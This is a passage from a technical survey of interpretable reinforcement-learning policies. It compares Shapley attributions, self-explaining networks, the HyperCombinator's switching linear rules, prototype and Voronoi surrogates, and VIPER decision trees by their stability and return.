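Papers don't always make clear which meaning of "stable" applies. In the abstract of *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) mention "more stable interpretable policies", where "stable" describes the policies and not their explanations. Wabartha and Pineau say that the jumps between their linear rules are not a problem for "stability in practice". That seems to refer to control, and it doesn't make the coefficients more stable.

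### Coefficients and Shapley values

The simplest feature attribution for a linear rule is the coefficient wᵢ, or the product wᵢxᵢ for each feature's contribution to a particular action. In state (0.5, 2), the switching policy chooses u = −1, and the products attribute this value entirely to x₁.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a simple majority wins. Any two parties can pass a law and none can alone, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3. The values measure what each player adds to the possible coalitions, so they needn't match the players' sizes.

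For a policy, the features are the players. Let F be the set of all n features, and let v(C) be the action to expect when only the features in C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every set C that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change in the expected action when feature i becomes known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. When the actions are discrete, v(C) is the probability of one action instead of its expected size.

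Shapley's 1953 theorem says that this is the only attribution that satisfies four axioms.

- Efficiency: the values of all features add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing.
- Linearity: if a policy is a weighted average of two others, each feature's value is the same weighted average of its values for those two.
- Symmetry: two features get equal values if they always add the same amount to any set of other features.
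- Nullity: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing v(F) − v(∅) equally among all the features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but still gives credit to a feature that does nothing.

To apply the formula to the switching policy, suppose x₁ is −0.5 or 0.5 and x₂ is 0 or 2, independently and with equal probability. In the state (0.5, 2), the expected actions are:

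| Known features | States to average over | v |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 0 |
| x₁ = 0.5 | (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 2) | (1 − 1)/2 = 0 |
| x₂ = 2 | (−0.5, 2) and (0.5, 2) | (1 − 1)/2 = 0 |
| Both | (0.5, 2) | −1 |

With two features there are two possible orders, each with a weight of ½:

φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(−1 − 0) = −0.5

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(−1 − 0) = −0.5

The two values add up to −1, as efficiency requires. Neither feature alone gives any information about the direction of the push, so both receive equal credit.

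Coefficients describe how u responds to each feature while the current rule applies. Shapley values describe how much knowing each feature changes the expected action, including through its effect on which rule applies. They also depend on which states the agent encounters. If x₁ were always 0.5 and only x₂ varied, the policy's formula would be the same, but x₁ would get 0 and x₂ would get the whole −1, the reverse of what one would expect from the coefficients.

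Li and colleagues argue that local Shapley values don't let users reproduce or predict an agent's behaviour, and the switching policy supports their argument. The values for all four states don't show that the policy switches at x₂ = 1 rather than at 0.3. Averaging them doesn't help much. φ₁ is 0.5 in two states and −0.5 in the other two, so it averages zero, as does φ₂. Qian and colleagues plot average magnitudes instead, which here would be 0.5 for each feature. A policy with the sign of every action reversed would have the same average magnitudes.

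Researchers also have to choose what to attribute. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of those outcomes. In their example, a car comes to a junction where a sign shows the direction and distance to its destination. The car turns right, as the sign directs, but the left turn leads there by an equally long route. The sign changes the car's behaviour, so direction and distance get credit for the action, but none for the expected return, which is 8 either way. At the next junction, where a wrong turn takes the car off the map, the expected return is 9 with the sign and 4 with a random turn, so direction and distance get 2.5 each.

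The number of sets in the formula doubles with every added feature. Cart-pole has four features and 16 sets, but a robot with 20 features has more than a million sets, and each set requires an average over states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train neural networks to estimate both the averages and the final values.

### What to assume about hidden features

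The formula uses v(C) even when C leaves out some features, but a policy needs a full state to choose an action, so the omitted features must be given substitute values.

The marginal rule, also known as the off-manifold rule, keeps the known values and fills in the others from randomly chosen states. This can produce impossible combinations, such as a person in census data who is both "never married" and "husband" (*Asymmetric Shapley values*, 2019). In cart-pole, the rule may combine a steep tilt with a velocity that never occurs at that tilt, and the network's response to that combination may be more or less arbitrary.

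The on-manifold rule uses only states that are consistent with the known features:

v(C) = Σ p^π(s′ | s_C) π(s′).

The sum runs over states s′, s_C stands for the known values, and p^π(s′ | s_C) is the probability that an agent following π is in s′, given those values. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) developed practical ways to estimate this kind of average for classifiers. Beechey and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Qian and colleagues all use the rule for policies. It gives the same answer as the marginal rule when the features are independent, as they are in the worked example.

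The rules give different answers when features are correlated. Suppose the policy is u = 2x₁, the values ±0.5 are equally likely, and x₂ is a second sensor whose reading always equals x₁. When both read 0.5, the marginal rule gives x₁ the full value of 1 and x₂ nothing. The on-manifold rule gives each 0.5, because either sensor is enough to predict the action. So a feature can get credit even though the policy's formula doesn't contain it. Similarly, the car follows the arrow at the first junction, but the on-manifold rule gives the distance half the credit for the turn because each distance on this route occurs at only one junction.

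Frye and colleagues see this as an advantage. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. The off-manifold value for sex fell to zero, as if the dependence had disappeared, while the on-manifold values were similar for both networks. In another experiment with 20 features, they knew which five made a data point an outlier. With very little noise, the off-manifold values failed to rank those five highest in a quarter of cases. With more noise, they failed in two-thirds of cases. The on-manifold values were wrong much less often.

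That experiment used artificial data with known exact probabilities. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out a problem with estimating these probabilities from recorded data. If every recorded value is unique, knowing one feature identifies the whole state, and all features get the same Shapley value. In cart-pole, where the measurements are continuous, each of the four features would get a quarter of the credit whatever the policy did. Yeh and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network, trained on the same records to estimate v(C), gives the same result. Beechey and Şimşek train their networks in essentially this way, so in continuous tasks their method depends on the network giving similar outputs for similar states.

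Yeh and colleagues also show that people can manipulate the explanations under both rules by changing a model only where data is scarce, and they propose a third rule that accounts for the density of the data. The choice between the two common rules should depend on the reader's purpose. An engineer who wants to know what happens when one of two matching sensors fails needs the marginal rule, because a failed sensor produces the unusual combinations that the on-manifold rule excludes. The on-manifold rule is better for someone who wants to know what information the agent's normal behaviour reflects.

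### How self-explaining networks keep their coefficients steady

A self-explaining network computes

f(s) = w₁(s)h₁(s) + … + w_k(s)h_k(s),

where each h is an interpretable feature or concept and a neural network produces the coefficients w. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allow other ways of combining the terms, as long as each term contributes separately and a larger term never lowers the output.

If the features are the raw measurements, the training penalty that keeps w nearly constant around each state s is

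‖∇f(s) − w(s)‖.

The gradient ∇f(s) lists how fast the output really changes with each measurement. For an ordinary linear rule, the gradient equals the coefficients and the penalty is zero. When the coefficients depend on the state, the product rule of calculus adds a term for each measurement xⱼ:

∂f/∂xⱼ = wⱼ + Σᵢ xᵢ ∂wᵢ/∂xⱼ.

The penalty is the size of these added terms, so it is large when changes in the coefficients strongly affect the output. For learned concepts, the penalty multiplies w(s) by the rate at which the concepts change with the raw inputs.

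A smooth version of the switching policy, with w₁ = −2 tanh(k(x₂ − 1)) and w₂ = 0, illustrates the penalty. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so w₁ falls from about 2 to about −2 as x₂ passes 1, and a larger k makes the fall sharper. At (0.5, 1), the output changes with x₂ at a rate of −k, although the stated coefficient of x₂ is zero. The penalty there is therefore k, the size of the effect that the explanation leaves out. It is 100 for a sharp switch with k = 100 and 1 for a gentle switch with k = 1. However, the gentle switch no longer acts as the original policy did, because at x₂ = 0.5 its coefficient of x₁ is 0.92 instead of nearly 2.

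The training objective is the prediction error plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for stability. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's digit-recognition experiment, accuracy was 99.11% with no penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one. They found the same general trade-off on two other datasets, although some penalty often improved accuracy, probably by discouraging overfitting. These models were all classifiers. In reinforcement learning, the policy's usual training loss would replace the prediction error, and the reduction in return could be quite different.

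The penalty is only a proxy for stability, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge. With the original, abrupt switch, the coefficients are constant on each side, so the penalty is zero except in states exactly on the boundary, which training would almost never sample. The method therefore needs coefficients that change smoothly, and it can't stabilize a policy that chooses among fixed rules.

### Which properties fit together

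The table applies the definitions to four kinds of policy. The "small tree" has a linear rule in each leaf, like the switching policy.

| Policy | Transparency | Global explanation | Explanation stability | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear policy with few features | Yes | Yes, the formula | Yes, the coefficients never change | Coefficients that hold everywhere |
| Small tree | Yes | Yes, the whole tree | No, the coefficients jump at thresholds | Coefficients, which omit a feature's effect on the choice of leaf |
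| Network with smoothly varying coefficients | Only the final weighted sum | No | Yes, as far as the penalty works | Coefficients that hold near one state |
| Plain network with Shapley values | No | No | Limited by how abruptly the action changes | One set of values per state |

The linear policy has all four properties when its coefficients are the explanation. Shapley values can be less stable. If u = 100x₁, the coefficient is the same in every state, but the Shapley value of x₁ changes 100 times as fast as x₁.

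The small tree is not stable, whatever thresholds it uses. If a policy has two or more different lists of coefficients and its states form a continuous space, the coefficients must jump somewhere. A policy with two or more different linear rules therefore cannot satisfy a Lipschitz bound on its coefficients. The reader can avoid the problem by treating the whole tree as the explanation, since the tree is the same in every state. This works for a tree with two leaves but is much less attractive for one with 64.

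Smoothly varying coefficients avoid jumps by passing through infinitely many intermediate lists, but the only description of all these lists is the neural network that generates them. Stability doesn't rule out a short global explanation here, since the function −2 tanh(k(x₂ − 1)) is both smooth and short. But the penalty doesn't favour short formulas, so a designer who wants one has to require it separately.

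Adding Shapley values to a plain network doesn't change the network, so it doesn't make it more transparent. How stable the values are depends on how stable the network's actions are. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that if the network's output changes by at most L per unit of distance, its Shapley values under the marginal rule change by at most 2√n × L per unit. For the four cart-pole measurements (n = 4), that is 4L. Khan and colleagues obtain the same factor for their probabilistic version. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) derives a similar bound, which multiplies the sensitivity of the model by the sensitivity of the explanation method, and gives a case that reaches the bound.

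The efficiency axiom also sets a lower limit on how much the values change. They must add up to the action minus a fixed average, so when the action changes by some amount, the vector of values must move by at least that amount divided by √n. In the switching policy, u changes by 2 at the switch, so the Shapley values must move by at least 2/√2, or about 1.41. They move from (0.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, −0.5), which is exactly this minimum. A smoother attribution would violate efficiency and hide the reversal of the action.

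Coefficients, however, can jump even when the action doesn't. The policy u = |x₁| is continuous, but its coefficient flips from −1 to 1 at zero. Its Shapley values are still stable under the marginal rule. A network of the kind Wabartha and Pineau analyse, whose units output zero for negative inputs, can compute this policy with two units.

The on-manifold rule can make Shapley values less stable. Lin and colleagues' bound replaces L with L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible size of the output and M measures how quickly the likely values of the hidden features change with the known ones. For two normally distributed features on the same scale, M is about 0.6 if their correlation is 0.5 and about 5 if it is 0.99. With actions between −1 and 1, this adds about 1.2 to L in the first case and 10 in the second. Lin and colleagues note that their bounds are often much too pessimistic. They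 also find that, under the on-manifold rule, two models that agree on all realistic inputs get identical values, which is helpful when a surrogate replaces a network. This also means the values can't distinguish the switching policy from "always choose u = 1" if the agent only visits (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 2).

Stability can conflict with usefulness. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) consider people who want to know how to change their inputs to get a better decision. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it always points towards a change that the person can make and that improves the decision enough. They prove that for some continuous models no attribution can be both recourse sensitive and continuous. Continuity is a weaker requirement than a Lipschitz bound.

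The policy u = x₁² shows why. Suppose an operator wants to raise u by at least 1 and can move x₁ by at most 1. Only an upward move works if x₁ is slightly above zero, and only a downward move if it is slightly below. A continuous attribution would have to pass through zero in between, where it would give no direction, although at x₁ = 0 a move either way would succeed. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving several attributions at once in such cases, so the operator would see both options. A linear policy doesn't have this problem, because the direction that increases the action is the same in every state.

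## Policies built from a few linear rules

Explanations of a policy that switches between linear rules can't be stable at the switch, but the policy may still be short enough to read in full. That depends on how many rules a hard task needs and whether a person can follow how the policy selects among them. The HyperCombinator, which Wabartha and Pineau tested on 23 simulated control tasks and four mazes, is the fullest attempt to build such a policy to satisfy a list of properties.

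### Why a neural network has too many pieces

The piecewise linear networks that Wabartha and Pineau analyse consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and is off when z is negative. Here is a network with one input and two such units:

u = 2 max(0, x + 1) − 3 max(0, x − 1).

The two units produce three linear pieces. Below x = −1 both units are off and u = 0. Between −1 and 1 only the left-hand unit is on, and u = 2x + 2. Above 1 both are on, and u = 5 − x.

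Large networks work the same way. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the computation is multiplication and addition, which reduces to one list of coefficients per action. (This isn't true of Vos and Verwer's cart-pole networks, because tanh has no linear pieces.) Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to count the linear regions. They record a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and treat each distinct string of digits as a separate region. Then they follow the agent through an episode and calculate exactly where units switch on or off along the straight line from each state to the next.

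In theory, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Wabartha and Pineau cite a bound that allows more than 4,000 regions for a network with one input and two layers of 64 units. Real networks have far fewer. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick showed that the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units, which is 128 in this example. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they found that the total number of regions typically stays far below the maximum throughout training. Cohan and colleagues trained policies with PPO on four simulated walking and swimming robots, using 18 network shapes with between 32 and 192 units, and found roughly the same relationship between regions and units. Extra depth increased the number of regions only a little.

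"Surprisingly few" linear functions are still far too many for a reader to follow. The network that used about 950 of them in 1,000 steps had two layers of 1,024 units and controlled a robot in Cheetah run, a task that rewards running speed. It almost never used the same function twice, even though running repeats similar movements with every stride.

Many of these pieces are probably unnecessary. Cohan and colleagues found that the number of borders along the final policy's path grew by only about 50% during training, and that borders were about as dense along paths of random actions. So training doesn't seem to concentrate detail where the agent needs fine control. Networks they trained to imitate the finished policies earned similar returns while crossing significantly fewer borders. The imitators started from a different kind of initial weights, which may explain part of the difference,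 but a high count still seems to depend a lot on how the network was trained.

Shrinking the network reduces the number of linear pieces in a policy, but it also lowered the return when Wabartha and Pineau tried it on Cheetah run. The networks needed at least 200 distinct pieces per episode to reach a return of 700. Those with fewer than 100 pieces barely passed 600, while the larger networks reached about 800. A network with a single layer of four units used only 4 to 10 pieces, but its return was around 400.

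They also tried penalising large weights, but the results changed abruptly as the penalty increased. With a penalty of 0.00001, the big network earned 815 and used 917 pieces, but with a penalty ten times as strong, it earned 0.8 and used one piece. Distillation into a network with 32 hidden units also failed, despite a million labelled observations, and adding states that the small network had reached by itself didn't help.

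### How the HyperCombinator works

An ordinary network mixes together two jobs, deciding which linear rule applies and applying it. The HyperCombinator separates them. A neural network, which I'll call the selector, reads the state s and picks one of K rules. The coefficients of the rules sit in a table. If the selector picks rule k, the action is

u = tanh(Wₖs + b),

where Wₖ holds the coefficients of rule k, b is a list of constants that all the rules share, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The designer fixes K in advance. Most of the experiments use 8 or 64 rules, and Wabartha and Pineau call these versions HC8 and HC64.

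Fixing K limits the number of different coefficient lists, but not the number or shape of the regions where each list applies. Wabartha and Pineau wanted to keep the flexible partition of a neural network while using only a few linear rules, so one rule may apply in many scattered regions of the state space.

The selector is difficult to train. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each weight would affect the result. A tiny change in the selector almost never changes which rule scores highest, so the gradient of a hard choice is zero nearly everywhere. The HyperCombinator uses two standard tricks to get around this.

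The Gumbel-Softmax turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into shares that add up to 1:

yᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

Each g is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the selector try different rules, and τ is a temperature that controls how evenly the shares spread. Without the noise, three rules with scores of 2, 1 and 0.5 would get shares of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at τ = 1, and about 0.37, 0.32 and 0.30 at τ = 7.

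The straight-through estimator then rounds the shares to (1, 0, 0) when computing the action, so that only one rule acts, but computes the gradient as if the shares had never been rounded. Training can therefore still raise the score of another rule that should have scored higher. The gradient is technically wrong, but it is often good enough to learn from.

Wabartha and Pineau add the Gumbel noise only when they update the policy. When the agent acts, the selector picks the rule with the highest score, so the same state always gets the same rule until the next update.

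Sometimes the selector picks the same rule in every state, which leaves an ordinary linear policy. To prevent this, Wabartha and Pineau reward the selector for using a variety of rules across each batch of states. A higher temperature and a penalty on the weights of the selector's last layer also help. The rest of the training algorithm is unchanged. In the control experiments, that algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains the policy alongside a second network, the critic, that estimates Q. The critic can remain a black box because the finished policy doesn't use it.

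### Checking the six properties

Wabartha and Pineau count four of their properties as satisfied, and each deserves some qualification.

Sub-policy transparency holds in the sense that anyone can check a rule's arithmetic. But a policy can have many coefficients. Cheetah run has 17 measurements and 6 motors, so HC8's table contains 816 coefficients and HC64's contains 6,528. The suite's humanoid has 67 measurements and 21 motors, so even HC8 needs more than 11,000. The coefficients also describe the sum before tanh is applied. When the action is at 0.9, a small change in a measurement has only 19% of the effect it would have if the action were near zero.

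Separation holds because the straight-through estimator always selects a single rule, both during and after training. During training, the agent also adds random noise to its actions to explore, and an ordinary neural network sets the amount of noise. The finished policy does not add this noise.

Counterfactual reasoning is possible because there are only K rules. An engineer can calculate what each of the other seven would have done in the same state, but can't work out how the state would have had to differ for the selector to pick one of them. The second is often more useful to know after an accident.

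The rules generalize because there are few of them. Eight rules have to cover 1,000 steps, so each applies to 125 steps on average. However, the selector can still give different rules to two neighbouring states.

Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that the policy lacks the other two properties. It lacks assignation transparency because the selector is a neural network with three layers of 1,024 units. On Cheetah run, the selector has about 2.1 million weights, roughly twice as many as the SAC policy network it replaces. A reader has the complete table of rules but no readable account of when each one applies, so the policy isn't globally interpretable.

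The coefficients don't provide a causal explanation because they omit a measurement's effect on the choice of rule, as with x₂ in the two-rule example. Wabartha and Pineau say that the HyperCombinator provides neither feature importance nor causal explanations, and describe it as "interpretable conditioned on the choice of a sub-policy". If the robot falls over, its engineers can see which rule was active and what that rule did with the sensor readings, but not why the selector chose it. I think this limitation is more serious than it sounds, because choosing when to switch rules may be most of the skill.

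### Returns on the control tasks

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated bodies, from a cart with a pole to a humanoid. Wabartha and Pineau trained each type of policy ten times on each of 23 tasks, for a million steps per run. They summarised the normalised scores with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs.

| Policy | Interquartile mean | 95% interval | Tasks at most 3% worse than SAC |
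|---|---|---|---|
| HC8 | 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.83 | 57% |
| HC64 | 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 78% |
| SAC | 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.88 | – |

This is a good result given how little eight linear rules can express. HC8 clearly performs worse than SAC, since its interval lies entirely below SAC's. The intervals for HC64 and SAC overlap slightly, which Wabartha and Pineau take as a sign that HC64 loses very little performance.

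However, the interquartile mean ignores the worst quarter of runs, so complete failure on a few hard tasks would barely affect it. The percentages are more informative here. Out of 23 tasks, HC8 fell more than 3% short on ten and HC64 on five. HC policies also varied more during training than SAC did, and Wabartha and Pineau suspect that the Gumbel-Softmax is the cause.

Comparing the policies at a million steps may also favor the HC policies. Training continued to five million steps on four tasks, Cheetah run and three with the humanoid. On Cheetah run, both HC policies were ahead of SAC for about the first million steps, and then SAC overtook them. On two of the humanoid tasks, both were ahead between roughly one and three million steps, and on the third only HC64 was. With enough training, SAC matched or beat them on all four tasks. Having few rules therefore seems to speed up early learning,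 perhaps because each rule is trained on many states, but it somewhat lowers the final return. The gap in the table probably understates that reduction for tasks where SAC was still improving at a million steps.

Adding more rules doesn't always improve a policy. On Walker walk, a two-legged walking task, Wabartha and Pineau tried policies with 4, 8, 16 and so on up to 256 rules. Policies with four rules averaged more than 900 points out of a maximum of 1,000. Returns tended to rise up to 128 rules and then fell at 256, possibly because coordinating so many rules is hard to learn.

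### Reading the sequence of rules

We can see which rule is active at each step even when the selector is opaque. In Cheetah run, HC8 uses one rule for several steps, switches to another, and repeats the sequence with each stride. An ordinary network hardly ever uses the same linear piece twice, so it has no comparable sequence to plot.

Wabartha and Pineau look more closely at the swing-up version of cart-pole. Some rules swing the pole up, and one does most of the balancing afterwards. That rule has a negative coefficient for the cart's velocity, so it pushes left when the cart moves right. It also has a large positive coefficient for a measurement that is near zero when the pole is upright and positive when the pole leans right, so it pushes the cart right, back under the leaning pole. Two of the eight rules are almost identical, so the policy may need fewer than eight.

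In the harder maze tasks, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal position and gets very little reward on the way, so Wabartha and Pineau combined the HyperCombinator with RIS, an algorithm that guides training with imagined intermediate goals. HC64 and RIS's usual neural policy both did well in all four mazes, although their results varied a lot in the two hardest. HC8 usually solved only the simplest maze, and HC16 usually solved the two simplest. All the HC policies needed more training than the neural policy and failed more often. They also needed stronger regularisation, including a temperature of 7 instead of 1. At low temperatures, HC64 could not solve even the simplest maze.

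Wabartha and Pineau suggest that the extra difficulty may come from choosing the rule, since a maze requires navigation as well as control of the legs. If so, the policy relies more on its opaque part, which chooses the rule, when the task is more complex.

In one successful run, HC8 alternated between two rules to walk straight and between two others to turn, so the corridors and corners are easy to recognise in the plot. But this structure isn't guaranteed. One HC64 policy showed a clear pattern after half a million training steps, when it needed 410 steps to reach the goal. After two million training steps it needed only 252, but the pattern was much harder to see. An HC16 policy solved another maze without any obvious pattern, then lost the ability to solve it.

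### What happens at the boundaries

Neighbouring pieces of a ReLU network always meet, as the three pieces of the small example do at x = −1 and x = 1. HyperCombinator rules usually don't meet where the selector switches from one to another, so the action can jump there. A jump could make a robot jerk or flicker between two rules.

Wabartha and Pineau cite an experiment on Cheetah run to support their claim that the jumps cause no trouble in practice. They let the agent run for 100 steps, replaced its next 100 actions with random ones, and then gave back control. They did this 100 times for each type of policy. HC8 and HC64 lost about as much return as SAC did, and the plots show HC8 resuming its usual cycle of rules.

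This is decent evidence that the policies can recover from disturbances, but much weaker evidence about the jumps. The experiment doesn't measure how large the jumps are, how often the agent crosses a boundary, or what happens if a sensor reading fluctuates near one.

### Choosing by resemblance to known states

Akrour worked on both halves of the problem before the HyperCombinator existed. The 2018 architecture with the soft choice used linear rules and a neural selector. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, made the choice readable instead, at the price of simpler rules. Their policy stores a few prototype states, each with one fixed action, and in a new state it leans towards the actions of the prototypes that the state most resembles. The weight of prototype sᵢ is

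ψᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ wⱼ), with wᵢ = cᵢ exp(−τ‖s − sᵢ‖²),

where cᵢ is a learned importance and τ here sets how fast the influence fades with distance. The 1 in the denominator stands for a default action of zero, which takes over when the state is far from every prototype. This is a nice feature, because low weights tell an engineer that the policy is in unfamiliar territory.

Akrour and colleagues tested policies with 5 to 40 prototypes on seven tasks. With the most prototypes they tried on each task, their policies beat PPO on five tasks and TRPO, a related algorithm, on two. Policies with fewer prototypes were much easier to inspect, but both algorithms beat them on all seven tasks. On a four-legged walking task, a policy with ten prototypes learned to walk using 378 parameters, compared with 6,544 for the neural network. On a two-legged walker, even a policy with 40 prototypes learned only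 to stand.

The researchers required every prototype to be a state the agent had visited, which made training much harder. To test whether this requirement was worthwhile, they also let gradients adjust the prototypes freely. With an added constraint to keep the agent exploring, at least one of the free versions earned more reward than the original method on every walking task they compared. But some of the resulting prototypes were bodies in unnatural positions, with limbs passing through each other, and the researchers could no longer relate them to the robot's movements, as they could with real states. For example, a hopping robot relied on just three of its ten real-state prototypes, one to push off, one to turn the ankle and one to land. When training started with so few prototypes, the agent learned at most to keep its balance.

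Like the 2018 architecture, this policy lacks separation, because it blends the actions of several prototypes.

### Making the partition readable

In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) build a policy from linear rules and apply exactly one rule in each state, without a neural network to select it. Each rule belongs to a point in the state space, called a codeword, and the policy uses the rule whose codeword is nearest to the current state. This divides the state space into Voronoi cells, each containing the states nearest to one codeword.

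The method distils a trained network. It starts with one cell, records the network's actions, and fits a linear rule to those in each cell. When a rule's error gets too large at a point far enough from the existing codeword, the method adds a new codeword and a new rule. It occasionally merges neighbouring cells whose rules have become similar.

Deproost and colleagues tested this on two tasks in which the state is only two numbers. In SimpleGoal, an agent crosses a square to reach one corner while avoiding a pit in the middle. The example they analyse has 13 cells. Across all their distilled policies, the average return was 12.66, compared with 16.60 for the network. The median episode was only slightly worse, at 15.38 compared with 16.96, but around one episode in seven went badly wrong, with returns averaging about −8. This is roughly what one would expect from agents that fell into the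 pit, which carries a 10-point penalty. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The distilled policies performed about as well as the network, averaging 93.53 compared with 93.48, but the best one had 32 cells, which is a lot of rules for a problem with two measurements and one action.

The follow-up, *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026), uses fewer cells and decides where to add them with the original agent's critic. The critic estimates the value of the surrogate's action in each state, Q(s, π̂(s)), and the method places new codewords among the states with the lowest estimates.

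One of their Mountain Car policies has just three rules, where x is the car's position, v is its velocity and F is the force, limited to between −1 and 1:

| Codeword (x, v) | Rule |
|---|---|
| (−0.880, 0.002) | F = −8.97x + 30.0v − 6.66 |
| (−0.573, 0.000) | F = −1.85x + 39.9v − 1.57 |
| (−0.175, 0.044) | F = 1 |

Position varies by 1.8 units in this task and velocity by only 0.14, so position almost entirely determines which codeword is nearest. The nearest codeword changes at about x = −0.73 and x = −0.37, so we can replace the distances with these two thresholds and read the policy from left to right. Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, the middle rule becomes F = 39.9v − 0.64. It pushes a stationary car left, up the nearer slope, and pushes right once the car is moving right at more than about 0.016 per step. To the right of x = −0.37, the policy pushes right as hard as it can.

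This policy is as readable as any in the literature on switching policies, and it has assignation transparency, which the HyperCombinator lacks. But its cells depend on the units, so rescaling the velocity would change them even if the three codewords stayed the same.

The results on larger tasks are less encouraging. Deproost and colleagues ran the method 20 times on each of four tasks:

| Task | Measurements | Network's return | Surrogate's return | Average number of rules |
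|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 2 | 15.2 | 13.5 ± 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 93.7 | 90.8 ± 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 161.8 | 154.8 ± 24.9 | 55.9 |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 | 313.0 | 226.0 ± 39.4 | 116.7 |

The critic reduces the number of rules. When Deproost and colleagues placed new codewords at random instead, they got 152 rules on Lunar Lander and 364 on Bipedal Walker. The reward was slightly higher on Lunar Lander (160.8) and clearly lower on Bipedal Walker (195.1).

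Deproost and colleagues want to know how much worse the surrogate's actions are than the network's. I suspect that the difference between the critic's values, Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π̂(s)), would measure this better than Q(s, π̂(s)) alone. A state can have a low value because the robot is about to fall whatever it does, and an extra rule there wouldn't help. The difference would pick out the states where the surrogate's own mistake lowers the expected return. VIPER weights states by a similar gap for the same reason.

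Bipedal Walker is the hardest of the four tasks, and the surrogate loses 28% of the return there while using about 117 rules. With four motors, those rules contain around 11,700 numbers, and the codewords add another 2,800. The borders are no easier to read. A state is nearer to codeword c₁ than to c₂ when

2(c₂ − c₁)·s < ‖c₂‖² − ‖c₁‖²,

which is a weighted sum of all 24 measurements, and a cell can have as many as 116 such borders. In 2025 Deproost and colleagues had already noted that the cells are hard to interpret, that distance loses its meaning when there are many measurements, and that a future version should draw borders along the axes, as decision trees do. In 2026 they concede that the borders may be too complex to give any insight.

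Readable partitions may need far more rules than the HyperCombinator's eight, but the methods haven't been tested on the same tasks, and distillation may account for some of the difference. A fairer test would keep the eight rules of a trained HC8, replace only its selector with Voronoi cells or a small tree, and measure how much the return falls.

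## Trees, programs and additive networks compared on return

The HyperCombinator came close to its neural baseline on most tasks, but a neural network still chose which rule to apply. Decision trees, rule lists and programs make that choice with explicit tests, and additive policies don't need to make it because they use one formula everywhere. Each of these forms rules out some behaviour that a network could learn. Researchers measure how this restriction affects return by training a network on the same task and comparing the two. The gap is often small, and the readable policy sometimes gets the higher return, but the result depends a lot on the training method, the inputs and the policy size the researchers allowed.

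### Trees that imitate a network

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER to produce policies that software could verify. VIPER runs DAgger for several rounds, with the original neural network labelling the states that each new tree reaches, and keeps the best tree. It differs from DAgger only in sampling states more often when a mistake there would reduce the return more.

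An artificial example in the paper shows why the change could matter. One simple policy disagrees with the expert on a tiny share of its steps but earns nothing, while another disagrees on a large share but earns almost the full return. An algorithm that counts disagreements picks the first policy, and one that counts lost return picks the second.

VIPER's trees got perfect scores on cart-pole, on a toy version of Pong and on Atari Pong, so the return gap was zero. On Atari Pong, the trees received object positions instead of pixels. Bastani and colleagues could also check the trees formally. On toy Pong, their checker found a starting position from which the tree lost, and slightly lengthening the paddle fixed the problem.

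However, the trees had up to 1,000 nodes, far too many for a person to take in. Good small trees are hard to find. *SPOT* (2025) notes that finding the best tree policy is generally NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) also points out that a tree trained to imitate an expert performs poorly if no tree can approximate that expert well, even though a different tree might have solved the task another way.

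### Trees trained directly

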